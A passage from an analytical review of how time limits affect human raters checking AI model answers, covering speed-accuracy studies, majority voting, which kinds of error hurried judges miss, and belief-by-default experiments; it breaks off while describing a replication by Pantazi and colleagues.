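Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, tested much shorter limits on a purely visual task. They showed 30 people 250 photographs of dogs and asked which of ten breeds each dog was. Participants first studied 50 example photographs per breed and had to identify at least 27 of 30 dogs correctly without a time limit. The researchers then randomly assigned ten people to each of three viewing times. After the photograph disappeared, a rapid series of other images interfered with any lingering impression of it, and participants had unlimited time to click on a breed.

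Average accuracy was 88.3% after 100 milliseconds, 97.8% after 1,000 and 96.0% after 2,500. These figures count two similar terriers as one breed because participants found them hard to tell apart. Chance was little more than 10%, so accuracy above chance at 100 milliseconds was nearly nine-tenths of what it was at 1,000.

Lim and colleagues also report that people with one second did as well as people with no limit. This comparison between studies is weak. The people without a limit came from a different website and sorted small, blurry pictures into broad categories such as frogs and trucks. The 2,500-millisecond group did significantly worse than the people without a limit, but the extra second and a half of looking is unlikely to have done harm. Lim and colleagues suggest boredom, since participants couldn't answer until the time was up and four of the ten complained that it was too slow.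 Two or three weaker judges in a group of ten could also explain the result. Across the imposed times, accuracy rose steeply between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, with no sign of a further rise after that.

An experimenter must also decide how to score late answers. Lim and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein on "error-time curves", which are speed-accuracy curves that plot errors instead of accuracy. The study imposed various time limits on online tasks to find the least time people needed to do them well, and used that time to calculate a fair hourly wage. Its software blocked late submissions, and the researchers counted unfinished work as wrong. Scoring this way is reasonable for setting wages, but it makes short limits look worse for judging than they are, because a person who has decided on an answer but is still moving the mouse is counted as wrong.

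### When is a limit harmless?

In both kinds of task, the judge sees the evidence immediately or within a few lines. Accuracy then climbs quickly and levels off, and a limit set after that point barely reduces it. A limit set while accuracy is still climbing steeply does more harm. Taking away 900 milliseconds at that stage lowered the dog judges' accuracy by almost ten percentage points, while taking away 1,500 milliseconds from the longest viewing time did not lower it.

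A limit can also seem harmless because few people reach it. A 60-second limit, for example, doesn't affect someone who would have stopped after 13 seconds.

Neither reason applies well to a rater who has three minutes and a long story. She has to find the decisive passage first, and she would use the extra time if she needed to read the story. The QuALITY results suggest that her accuracy might level off temporarily after the first minute of searching. If it does, a company that compared limits of one and two minutes could wrongly conclude that accuracy had reached its maximum.

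### Some items need more time than others

Even a limit that barely changes average accuracy may make judgments on particular items much less accurate. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015) studied people judging whether a web page matched a name in a news article. For each of 13 names, the researchers plotted time taken against whether the judgment was right. Accuracy rose significantly with time for three names, fell significantly for two and showed no significant correlation with time for the other eight.

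Thirteen such tests would produce fewer than one significant result on average by chance alone, so the differences between items are probably real. Venanzi and colleagues relate these differences to difficulty. A judge can match "Switzerland" to a page about Switzerland at a glance, but "Southern Avenue" could refer to many things, so she may have to open the page to check.

However, the judges chose how long to take, so these profiles don't show what a limit would do. A profile could fall because people who recognize a name answer at once, while confused people hesitate and then get it wrong. The recorded times also include any breaks. And "relevant" was the right answer for all 13 names, so a careless judge who instantly accepted every page would have scored perfectly on them, which could also produce a falling profile.

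The dog photographs provide better evidence because Lim and colleagues imposed the viewing times. Cutting the time from 1,000 to 100 milliseconds lowered accuracy on dark-colored dogs by 7 percentage points, from 95.7% to 88.6%. On the 16 photographs where the dog was small in the frame, it lowered accuracy by 26 points, from 95.0% to 68.8%. Accuracy on the two groups was nearly the same at 1,000 milliseconds, so nobody could have predicted from those results alone that the shorter limit would lower accuracy much more on the small dogs.

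### Can a majority vote make up for haste?

If quick judgments are cheap, a company could collect several and take the majority. Suppose five judges each have a 60% chance of being right about an answer, and their mistakes are independent. At least three of them will be right 68% of the time, so the majority is right more often than a single judge. Adding more such judges makes the majority more reliable.

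Now suppose judges are 80% accurate on the easy half of the answers and 40% accurate on the hard half. Their average accuracy is still 60%, but the results of the vote are very different.

| Number of judges | Every item at 60% | Half at 80%, half at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 5 | 68% | 63% |
| 25 | 85% | 58% |
| Very many | 100% | 50% |

On the easy answers, five votes raise accuracy from 80% to 94%. On the hard ones, they lower it from 40% to 32%, because each judge is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely. With very many judges, the majority is right on every easy answer and wrong on every hard one. A manager who knows only that her raters average 60% can't tell which column applies to them.

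Judges who guess between two answers are right half the time, so their accuracy falls to 40% only if something draws them to the wrong answer, such as a plausible falsehood or a misleading phrase found in a quick search. On QuALITY, a strict majority of the five 45-second readers was right on only half of the questions, because the HARD half is defined as the questions most of them missed. The average reader, working alone, got 48%. Counting the most popular of the four answers would do somewhat better, because two right votes can beat three wrong votes split among the other answers. But pooling four readers who had five minutes also did little, raising accuracy from 48.6% to 50.0%.

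Voting works much better when people make different mistakes. Lim and colleagues repeatedly drew three people from each group and kept the photographs on which enough of them agreed. Among people who had seen the dogs for 100 milliseconds, the agreed breed was right 99.6% of the time, but they agreed on only 161 of the 250 photographs, compared with 212 in the one-second group. The researchers call their rule a two-thirds majority, but judges this accurate would have reached two votes out of three on well over 90% of the photographs, so the low count suggests that all three had to agree. The vote left about a third of the photographs undecided in the 100-millisecond group, and those would need another round with more time.

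Majority voting also improves relevance judgments. In Maddalena's experiment without a time limit, the average kappa rose from 0.39 for individual U.S. judges to 0.50 for majority votes, and from 0.32 to 0.47 in India. When five U.S. judges each saw a document for three seconds, their majority vote reached 0.39, the same as one judge with no limit. The five judges viewed the document for 15 seconds in total, while the single judge took 24 seconds on average. The actual time saved is less than this 9-second difference, because the hurried judges usually kept thinking after the document disappeared. The two experiments also used different documents, so the comparison only suggests that a few quick judgments are about as good as one slow judgment on this task.

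Pooling helps partly by diluting the influence of careless judges, but there are more direct ways to reduce it. Venanzi and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates a plausible range of answering times for each item and gives less weight to people who tend to answer outside it. Its pooled answers were up to 11% more accurate than those of the existing methods they tested. This kind of weighting can't correct a mistake that careful judges share.

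### Pooling what judges find

A majority vote also wastes information when the task is to find something. In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) asked people which of 157 household activities appeared in videos about 30 seconds long. They played each video at double speed and asked 52 questions at once, with follow-up questions where needed. Each person missed a lot, so the researchers had several people do it and counted an activity as present if at least one of them had ticked it. They found 76.7% of the known activities in 3.8 minutes of work per video. When they asked one question at a time, they found 66.7% in 7.1 minutes. The share of ticks that were correct was about the same for both methods.

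If each person notices an activity with probability r, and people miss things independently, then at least one of n people notices it with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at 40%, at least one of three people notices it 78% of the time, while a majority does so only 35% of the time. Counting an activity when anyone reports it works because people seldom tick an activity that isn't there. If they often did, adding people would also add false alarms. Extra viewers also add little if an activity is hard for anyone to see.

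The same idea might help hurried readers. In the earlier model of searching, a judge guesses until she finds the decisive passage and is 93% accurate after that. With 45 seconds, 39% of judges find it, so an individual is right 67% of the time and a majority of five 79% of the time. But there is a 92% chance that at least one of the five finds the passage. If that judge could recognize it and pass it to whoever makes the final decision, accuracy would be about 89%. Asking hurried judges to submit a quotation with their vote could improve accuracy more than adding judges, if the main difficulty is finding the passage rather than understanding it.

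### How long do judges take in practice?

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, had 420 paid judges compare answers written from search results. People wrote half of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the other half. Each questionnaire had 15 pairs of answers, with seven questions about each pair, such as which answer was easier to follow or covered more of the topic. Judges took 25 minutes per questionnaire on average, which is 100 seconds per pair, or about 14 seconds per question. The researchers' summary gives 0.6 minutes per judgment, but at that speed a questionnaire would take over an hour, which contradicts both the 25 minutes and the hourly pay they report.

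The answers were about 250 words long, so reading both in 100 seconds requires 300 words a minute and leaves no time for the seven questions. Many judges must have skimmed. They chose their own pace, and the only time limit was a minimum. Gienapp and colleagues rejected questionnaires finished in under ten minutes, which they describe as enough time for a fast reader to read half of each text. But judges were paid a flat $5.50 per questionnaire, so they had an incentive to finish soon after the ten-minute mark.

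The judges also had an easier job than checking facts. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness because it would have required closely comparing each answer with its sources. Even so, the judges agreed only weakly. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they averaged 0.19, and 0.41 after the researchers dropped roughly the least reliable quarter. For about a fifth of the pairs, the five judges reached no majority on most of the questions. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs themselves and agreed hardly better than chance, so more votes or more expertise would probably not have settled them.

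In *TripJudge* (Althammer, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2022), 135 computer science students judged whether documents were relevant to health searches. They chose their own pace and took 48 seconds per judgment on average. They were quickest with documents they called wrong (39 seconds) and slowest with those they called partly relevant (54 seconds). Each document got about three votes. After the researchers reduced the four grades to relevant or irrelevant, the judges' average kappa with one another was 0.63, but they agreed unanimously in only 48% of cases. The students weren't medical experts, and their agreement doesn't show that they were right.

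These times are similar to the limits that did little harm in the relevance experiments, and they may be long enough to judge relevance or style. They are far too short to check an answer against a long source, and much shorter than the 20 minutes *JudgmentBench* allowed for evaluating legal answers.

### More judges or more time?

Suppose a company can pay for 225 seconds of judging per answer. It could hire one judge for the full time, three for 75 seconds each, or five for 45 seconds each. The table below uses the invented speed-accuracy curve from earlier, at its original rate and at a fifth of that rate. It assumes that all answers are equally hard and that judges make independent mistakes, which favors voting.

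| Judges | Time each | Rate of 1/60 per second | Rate of 1/300 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 seconds | 93% | 77% |
| 3 | 75 seconds | 92% | 66% |
| 5 | 45 seconds | 87% | 61% |

On the faster curve, one slow judge and three quicker ones are almost equally accurate. If the company triples its budget, three judges with 225 seconds each reach 98% and nine with 75 seconds each reach 99%, so it should spend the extra money on more judges. On the slower curve, dividing the time among more judges lowers accuracy. Even with triple the budget, one judge with 675 seconds (91%) is more accurate than three with 225 seconds each (87%). As a rule, the company should give each judge enough time to get past the steep part of the curve before it adds more judges.

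The case for giving judges more time is stronger when some answers mislead people in a hurry. When judges are right less than half the time on such answers, adding more votes makes the majority less accurate. If more time raises each judge's accuracy on these answers by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, the accuracy of a majority of five rises by 36 points, from 32% to 68%.

Judges also need time to watch or read the material, however many questions they then answer. Sigurdsson and colleagues found that people needed about 14 seconds to watch a video and just over one second for each question, so someone answering a single question would spend nearly all their time watching. Asking only one question wastes even more time when the material is a long text. The untimed QuALITY judges avoided this by answering 20 questions per story. A company with many answers to check against the same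 document should therefore give them all to a few people who have time to read it, although one person's misreading could then affect their judgment of every answer.

The company could also start with quick votes and send only the disputed answers to a slow judge. This suits tasks like the dog photographs, where hurried judges who agreed were nearly always right. It is riskier when the wrong answer is tempting. If judges are 40% accurate on the hard answers, at least four out of five agree on the wrong verdict about a third of the time, and the slow judge never sees those answers. To find out how often that happens, the company would have to send the slow judge a random sample of the undisputed answers as well.

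## Which errors stop being caught first?

If the time it takes to check an error is what matters, shorter time limits should make judges miss omissions and faulty inferences first and misspellings last. A judge can spot a misspelled word, or a sentence that contradicts itself, without opening the source. She can catch a wrong name or an invented quotation with one lookup. Some errors show only when she combines passages from different parts of the source. Omissions and faulty inferences probably take longest to catch, because no single spot in the answer looks wrong and she may have to read most of the source to notice the problem.

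Judges miss some errors however much time they have, so a high miss rate under a time limit doesn't show that a kind of error is among the first to stop being caught. Suppose hurried judges miss 40% of omissions and 10% of wrong names. If unhurried judges also miss 40% of omissions but only 2% of wrong names, the limit made judges worse only at catching wrong names. A fair test has to compare how often judges catch each kind of error with and without time pressure.

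### An answer with five errors

Suppose a 5,000-word magazine article tells the history of a ferry, and a rater has to judge a model's answer to the question "Why did the council close the Tarn ferry?" The answer reads:

> The council closed the Tarn ferry in March 1987, after the enginer Paul Dace found a crack in the hull. The boat had been carrying up to 400 people a day. Passengers must have stopped trusting it, because numbers had fallen all winter.

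Besides the misspelling, the answer gets the engineer's name wrong. The article calls him Peter. It mentions early on that the ferry made six crossings a day, and near the end that the boat held 40 people, so it could carry at most 240 people a day. Passenger numbers did fall all winter, but the article also mentions that a road bridge opened nearby in November. Finally, the answer leaves out the real reason for the closure. The council had voted in January to close the ferry to save money, before anyone inspected the hull.

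The table lists the estimated work needed to catch each error for a rater who has a search function and reads 200 words a minute. People read at about that speed when they are trying to learn something.

| Error | What the rater must do | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| "enginer" | Read the answer | 13 seconds |
| Wrong first name | Search for "Dace" and read a sentence | 10 to 20 seconds |
| 400 people a day | Find the number of crossings, find the boat's capacity, multiply | 1 to 2 minutes |
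| Passengers lost trust | Find the passage on passenger numbers, then look for other explanations | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Missing January vote | Read until the vote turns up | Up to 25 minutes |

The times depend on her tools and on luck. People can scan for a known word at up to about 600 words a minute, so finding the engineer's name without a search function could take more than eight minutes. With one, a search for "council" might happen to turn up the January vote within seconds. An invented quotation is as quick to check as a name, because a search that finds nothing shows that the quotation isn't in the article. If a search for "400" finds nothing, the total could still be correct, because the article might give only the figures that add up to it.

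A rater who only has to call the answer right or wrong could reject it for the wrong name and stop checking. An answer whose only error is the missing vote is more worrying.

A simple model gives a more exact idea of what a time limit would do. Suppose a check takes k steps, each step lasts 15 seconds on average, and the judge is equally likely to finish the current step at any moment. The chance that she completes the check within t seconds is

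P = 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where x = t/15

| Steps in the check | 45 seconds | 90 seconds | 180 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 35% | 85% | 100% |
| 8 | 1% | 26% | 91% |

Cutting the limit from 180 seconds to 90 mainly affects the eight-step check, while cutting it again to 45 affects the four-step check most. So if an experiment compares only two limits, the choice of limits could affect which kind of error shows the biggest drop in detection. The model overestimates how well a judge would do, because it assumes that she knows what to check and spends all her time on it. A real judge has to divide her time among many claims without knowing which ones are wrong.

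An experimenter could directly test the order in which judges stop catching different kinds of errors by planting one error in each answer and randomly assigning judges to different time limits. Detecting a drop from 85% to 75% in how often judges catch one kind of error takes about 250 independent judgments per limit. The planted errors should be equally important and equally spread through the source, or the experimenter can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of how much work each kind of error takes to check. Older experiments on reading, programming and medical images provide evidence about parts of the order.

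### Misspellings and wrong words

Hurried judges should miss correctly spelled but wrong words more often than misspellings, if they cut back on following the meaning. A reader can reject "enginer" without understanding the sentence, because it isn't a word. To notice that an answer mentions a crack in the "hall" instead of the "hull", the reader has to follow the meaning.

Typical reading speeds fit this. People looking for words in the wrong order can go through a text at about 450 words a minute, more than twice the speed at which they read to learn. But these speeds don't show how many misspellings and wrong words the same people would miss at that speed.

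*Processing changes across reading encounters* reports five experiments in which people read a text more than once. Readers got faster with each reading, and in the first experiment they remained just as good at detecting nonwords in the passage. They also got faster when the typeface changed between readings, so familiarity with the look of the words doesn't explain the gain in speed.

These readers sped up because they knew the text, and nobody was rushing them. So fast reading doesn't always make people worse at spotting misspellings, but a deadline on an unfamiliar text might. A rater who reads several similar answers to one question may get some of the same benefit from familiarity. Misspellings matter little when judging AI models, because current models seldom make them. Wrong but correctly spelled words matter more, and a sentence with the wrong name in it usually reads normally.

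### Main points, details and inferences

Research on skimming comes closer to the task of checking an answer against a source. Duggan and Payne (2009), in *Text Skimming*, review four experiments that the psychologist Michael Masson published in 1982. People read texts of 400 to 1,000 words at different speeds. Masson restricted their reading time in three experiments and told them how fast to read in the other. The readers then judged whether statements fitted the text. Some statements covered its main points, some minor details, and others required an inference from it. Masson made the false statements by changing the meaning of true ones.

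As people read faster, their sensitivity (d′) fell by roughly the same amount for all three kinds of statement. In 1984, Carver similarly found that giving people less time to read 100-word passages lowered their scores about equally on the passage's overall structure and on its details. In 2000, Dyson and Haselgrove had people read 500-word texts at normal speed and about twice as fast. Reading faster lowered scores, but not significantly more for details than for general information.

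Equal losses are awkward for the ordering, because an inference should take more work than a detail. But it is hard to say what counts as an equal loss when people start from different levels, as Duggan and Payne point out. At normal speed, Masson's readers had a d′ of about 2.2 for main points and 1.8 for details in stories. Suppose hurrying lowers both by 1.0. For judges without acceptance bias, accuracy then changes as follows:

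| | Normal speed | Hurried | Chance-corrected score | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main points | 86.4% | 72.6% | 0.62 | 2.0 times |
| Details | 81.6% | 65.5% | 0.49 | 1.9 times |

Time limits reduce d′ equally for main points and details. Accuracy falls more for details, by about 16 percentage points compared with 14 for main points, and details also have the lower chance-corrected score. The error rate, however, grows by a slightly larger proportion for main points. The drop in percentage points is the better measure of how many extra errors get past a hurried judge, and it is larger for details.

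Duggan and Payne ran four experiments, each with 32 students. The texts were two articles, one on hypnosis and one on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), each a little over 3,000 words long. Students had 313 or 325 seconds per article, so reading all of it would have required 600 words a minute, whereas Masson put normal reading speed at about 225 words a minute. Each student skimmed one article in full and read half of the other at a normal pace. After each article disappeared, they judged 54 statements about it from memory, half of them false.

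These are the averages for skimmed articles across the four experiments:

| Statements about | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main points | 80% | 32% | 1.43 |
| Details | 64% | 38% | 0.77 |
| Inferences | 76% | 34% | 1.22 |

Skimmers had the lowest sensitivity (d′) for details in every experiment, although the ordering would make inferences harder. But their ability to catch errors differed little by type. They rejected 68% of false main points, 66% of false inferences and 62% of false details. The gap in d′ comes mostly from true statements, because skimmers often failed to recognize details that were in the article.

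Working from memory probably made details harder for the students than they would be for a rater with the source open. A student who hadn't noticed a number couldn't look it up. A rater can search for it, though she still has to make inferences herself. In the 45-second QuALITY test, where people could search, the few questions that asked them to finish a phrase were mostly easy.

The inferences may also have been easier than most. Duggan and Payne chose ones that seemed important, so people who had picked up only the gist of the article could judge many of them. Some false inferences also sounded doubtful. One was that identical twins have similar ADHD rates only because of their environment, which a student who knew a little about genetics could have rejected without reading the article. But a faulty inference in a model's answer, such as the claim about the ferry's passengers, may sound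 reasonable.

These experiments also can't show how much the time limit lowered accuracy, because nobody had enough time to read a whole article normally. They compare skimming the whole article with reading only the first or second half in the same limited time. In the first experiment, d′ for main points was 1.67 after skimming and 1.13 after reading half. Skimming had no significant advantage for details and inferences. So a hurried rater who skims the whole source will probably catch more errors about its main points than one who starts at the beginning and runs out of time, but may catch no more errors about details and inferences.

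It's less clear whether skimmers recognize the important passages and read those. In the second experiment, the comparison group saw half of every paragraph and did about as well as the skimmers, so skimming may work mostly because it samples a little of everything. Masson doubted that skimmers could pick out the important passages. But in *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne reanalyzed eye movements from their earlier study and concluded that people could direct their attention to the most important information and that doing so improved their scores. The texts may explain part of the disagreement, because Masson's were short and left little to skip. Skimmers can also only skip well if the text gives some hint of what comes next.

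The eye movements also showed that skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph than on the second, more on paragraphs near the top of a page, and more on earlier pages than on later ones. If raters skim in the same way, they will be more likely to miss an error when the sentence that exposes it comes late in a paragraph or late in the source, even if the error takes only one step to check. Duggan and Payne didn't report how accuracy varied with position, so this is a guess.

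### Distant passages and omissions

A reader often has to look back to notice that two passages conflict. In *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, people looked back more often at sentences that conflicted with information elsewhere in the text than at consistent ones. They varied greatly in how they read and whether they noticed the conflict. These readers had no time limit, so some people apparently miss contradictions even when they can take as long as they like.

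Rereading also helps people understand ordinary text. When the experiment in *Don't Believe What You Read (Only Once)* masked each word as soon as the reader's eyes had moved past it, comprehension suffered.

People in a hurry seem to look back very little. In Duggan and Payne's first experiment, skimmers returned to a page only once on average, and 31 of the 32 otherwise went through the pages in order. They weren't checking a particular claim, whereas a rater judging the ferry answer has a reason to jump around. Still, these findings make it plausible that time pressure leads judges to miss conflicts between distant passages. A direct test would count how many such conflicts people catch under different time limits.

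The layout of the source can matter too. In one of Duggan and Payne's experiments, students could only move up and down through a hierarchy of pages, and skimming was no better than reading half of the article. In another, links also connected pages on the same level, and skimming helped with main points again. The d′ for main points was 1.19 in the first layout and 1.44 in the second. Different students took part in the two experiments, so chance may explain some of this difference. But a rater who has to scroll back and forth between two passages, or between the source and the answer, has less time to read.

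The limit on catching omissions is firmer, because the rater may not know what to search for. She would have to read 1,667 words a minute to finish the ferry article in three minutes. *So much to read, so little time*, a 2016 review by Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, explains that people can't read faster than about 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding, because the eyes take in only a little text at each stop and need time to move to the next.

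At 200 words a minute, the rater reads 12% of the article in three minutes, so she has about a 12% chance of coming across the January vote if she doesn't know where to look. Skimming would cover more of the text, but she might read the sentence about the vote without realizing why it mattered. She could improve her chances by asking what a complete answer ought to mention. For example, she could search for "vote" or "budget" because councils often close things to save money.

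### Finding defects in programs

Programmers reviewing code also look for very different kinds of errors, from a missing bracket visible on one line to a wrong assumption that may only show when the reviewer compares two distant parts of the program. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed records on two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The programmers had used the Personal Software Process, which includes reviewing one's own work.

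When programmers reviewed no more than 200 lines an hour, they found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code. Review speed still mattered after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for differences in ability between programmers. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would cover only ten lines in three minutes.

The programmers chose how fast to work, and those who slowed down may also have been more careful, so a deadline might have a smaller effect than these records suggest.

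The totals also don't show which defects went unnoticed. Syntax errors, which break the rules of the programming language, make up about 40% of the defects that people introduce while coding with this method. A reviewer who caught all of those, but only a fifth of the defects that require understanding what the program does, would still find more than half overall (52%).

In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius sorted 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews by type, but they did not vary the review time. About 75% of the defects would not have changed what the program visibly did. Reviewers may mostly notice surface problems, or most problems in code may be of that kind. The data can't show which is true because they leave out the defects reviewers missed.

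Code review is like checking a long answer in that both involve following connections across a text. But these programmers were reviewing their own code, so they already knew how its parts were supposed to fit together, while a rater usually sees both the answer and the source for the first time.

### Finding disease on medical images

Like a rater looking for omissions, a radiologist examining a scan doesn't know what she will find or where, so she has no keyword to search for. *Significant Number Of Misses and Mistakes May Occur When Radiologists Increase Reporting* (2015) describes an experiment by Sokolovskaya and colleagues, who had five radiologists each report on 24 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. The scans varied in complexity, and each radiologist read 12 at their normal speed and 12 at twice that speed.

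At normal speed, the radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases, or 10%. At double speed they made them in 16 of 60, or 27%, and four of the five radiologists did worse. With so few cases, the real increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points, and the range would be wider if it accounted for the same five people producing all the reports. Sokolovskaya and colleagues also recorded minor misses, but they classified misses by how serious they were, not by how much searching the radiologist would have needed to avoid them.

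In an analysis of 254 errors by neuroradiologists, the radiologist had failed to see something in 190 cases and had seen it but misinterpreted it in the other 64. Failures to see were associated with faster reading, at about six cases an hour compared with five. Misinterpretations were about twice as likely among radiologists with five years of experience or less. If judging text works similarly, hurrying would mainly make people miss the decisive passage, while faulty reasoning about a passage they had found would depend more on skill. But the radiologists' pace varied with their normal work, and busy shifts may differ from slower ones in other ways.

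Other records of ordinary work show no link between time and errors. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?*, CT reports with errors took 25.8 minutes on average, and those without took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. These radiologists chose how long to spend on each scan, so their results don't contradict Sokolovskaya's. The samples were also small, with 27 CT exams and 30 X-rays.

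How visible a problem is also matters. To separate the effects of visibility and time, Oestmann, Greene and colleagues (1988), in *Lung lesions*, showed four observers X-rays of 40 people with subtle lung cancers, 40 with obvious ones and 40 healthy people, for a quarter of a second or longer. *Chest "gestalt" and detectability of lung lesions* describes a follow-up in which three readers viewed 60 X-rays for 0.25, 1 or 4 seconds or without a time limit. Rotating some of the X-rays kept all the information but disturbed the readers' immediate overall impression of the chest. This made both subtle and obvious tumors harder to detect, at both short and long viewing times.

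Radiologists therefore seem to rely partly on an overall impression that forms very quickly. A rater can't form one of a long source, because she has to read it word by word. She can form a quick impression of the answer, but a well-written answer may look the same whether or not it is true. Also, an error can be as hard to notice as a subtle tumor and still take few steps to check. The wrong first name in the ferry answer takes one step, but nothing about it looks wrong.

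People may look straight at an error and still miss it. *Detection or decision errors?* recorded where observers looked while searching chest X-rays for early lung cancers, and found that they had looked at most of the nodules. A rater can likewise read the sentence about six crossings a day without connecting it to the figure of 400. More time to search won't help her unless she also compares the two.

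### How much of the ordering has evidence behind it?

The best evidence comes from experiments that imposed a faster pace, in which hurrying caused people to miss more. Masson's readers missed more main points, details and inferences, and Sokolovskaya's radiologists missed more serious findings. The evidence that errors escape in a particular order is much weaker. Masson's comparison doesn't support the claim that errors about inferences escape much sooner than errors about details, although his readers were tested on what they had read and couldn't check a claim by searching.

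The place of omissions in this order is an inference from reading speed, because a rater with three minutes can't read a 5,000-word source and often has nothing specific to search for. Errors that need two passages come before errors that need one lookup, an inference based on the number of steps and on how rarely skimmers turn back. Wrong words probably escape before misspellings, but this is based on an argument about how people read. The code reviews can't confirm this order, because the programmers chose their own pace and the detection figures combine all kinds of defect.

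## Do hurried judges discern less, or accept more?

A hurried judge can accept more wrong answers because she has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (lower sensitivity, or d′) or because she has become more willing to call answers right (a change in acceptance bias). Neither her accuracy alone nor the number of errors she missed is enough to tell which has happened.

### Two judges who miss the same errors

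Suppose half of the answers are right. Without a time limit, judges A and B each accept 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Under a time limit, both accept 40% of the wrong answers, but they accept very different shares of the right ones.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 90% | 20% | 85% | 2.12 |
| Hurried judge A | 75% | 40% | 67.5% | 0.93 |
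| Hurried judge B | 97% | 40% | 78.5% | 2.13 |

To calculate d′, convert each acceptance rate to a z-value, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it. Then subtract the z-value for wrong answers from the one for right answers:

- Unhurried: 1.282 − (−0.842) = 2.12
- Judge A: 0.674 − (−0.253) = 0.93
- Judge B: 1.881 − (−0.253) = 2.13

The average of the same two z-values measures readiness to accept, with 0 meaning the judge leans neither way. It is 0.22 for the unhurried judge, 0.21 for judge A and 0.81 for judge B. So judge A is no readier to accept than the unhurried judge, but she has lost more than half of her sensitivity. Judge B is as sensitive as the unhurried judge and differs only in being readier to accept.

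Accuracy can even rise while a judge accepts more wrong answers. If four in five answers are right, the unhurried judge's accuracy is 88.0% and judge B's is 89.6%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the time limit had helped, although judge B accepts twice as many wrong answers as the unhurried judge.

### Do people believe what they read by default?

One theory predicts that hurried judges will accept more answers. The philosopher Spinoza held that people believe a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterward, whereas Descartes held that they can understand it first and then decide whether to believe it. If Spinoza was right and rejecting takes time, a judge who runs out of time should still believe what she has just read.

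Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested this by interrupting people. In one experiment, participants saw statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox", for eight seconds each, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded, and participants had to respond to it as quickly as they could. Later they tried to recall which statements had been true. Without a tone, they correctly identified 55% of both the true and the false statements. With one, they correctly identified 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones.

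*You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) extended the claim to judgments about people. In the first of three experiments, 35 participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime seem worse and the other milder. Half the participants also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while they read the false statements.

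Undistracted participants recommended 7.03 years in prison when the false statements made the crime seem worse, and 6.03 years when the statements made it seem milder. Distracted participants recommended nearly twice as long a sentence in the first case as in the second, according to an essay on the website Read the Sequences. They also remembered more of the false statements as true, but their memory for the true statements was no different from that of undistracted participants.

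Only the third experiment used time pressure. Participants read false information about a college student and then rated how much they liked the student. Again, those under pressure were more likely to believe the false information. *You don't have to believe*, by Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, describes an earlier experiment in which people learned facts about an imaginary animal called a "glark". They were more likely to call a false statement true if they had speed-read it beforehand.

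The theory predicts a different pattern from either judge A's or judge B's. Suppose a time limit stops a judge from rejecting some of the wrong answers but doesn't change how she treats the right ones. She then accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Her d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.53 and her readiness to accept rises from 0.22 to 0.51, so belief by default would make her both less discerning and more inclined to accept answers.

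In these experiments, the researchers told participants which statements were false, so participants only had to remember those labels. A rater has to discover for herself that an answer is wrong, and if she never finds the passage that contradicts it, she never has a label to remember.

### Objections to the theory

Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, argued that the effect depends on what people learn from finding out that a statement is false. If "a tica is a fox" is false, a tica could still be almost anything, but if "this person owns a television" is false, the person is unusual, which is easy to remember.

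Researchers showed 20 students photographs of people with statements about them, each labeled true or false, for four seconds. On some trials, a tone followed and the students had to classify it as high or low. This interruption made them more likely to remember a false statement as true when knowing it was false told them little, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast". It had no such effect when knowing the statement was false was informative. The sample was small, but the difference between the two kinds of statement was statistically clear (p = 0.005 in the comparison across participants).

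Their second experiment tested whether people believe a statement before they are told whether it is true. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They recognized related words, such as "optimist", in 626 milliseconds when they knew the statement was true, 698 when they didn't yet know, and 721 when they knew it was false. If people believed every statement at first, they should have recognized related words as quickly after the unlabeled statements as after the true ones.

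This objection is less reassuring for a company that hires raters than it might seem. Many errors in a model's answers resemble "a tica is a fox". A rater who learns that the ferry in the earlier example did not carry 400 people a day still doesn't know how many it carried. According to Hasson and colleagues, interruption does make people forget that such statements are false.

A more serious problem is that two later experiments using distraction didn't reproduce the 1993 result. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, adapted the crime reports. In the first experiment, 74 students listened to the reports, with one speaker reading the true statements and another the false ones. Half of the students also counted forms of the French verb *avoir*. In the second, 43 students read the reports on a screen, in a procedure very close to the original.

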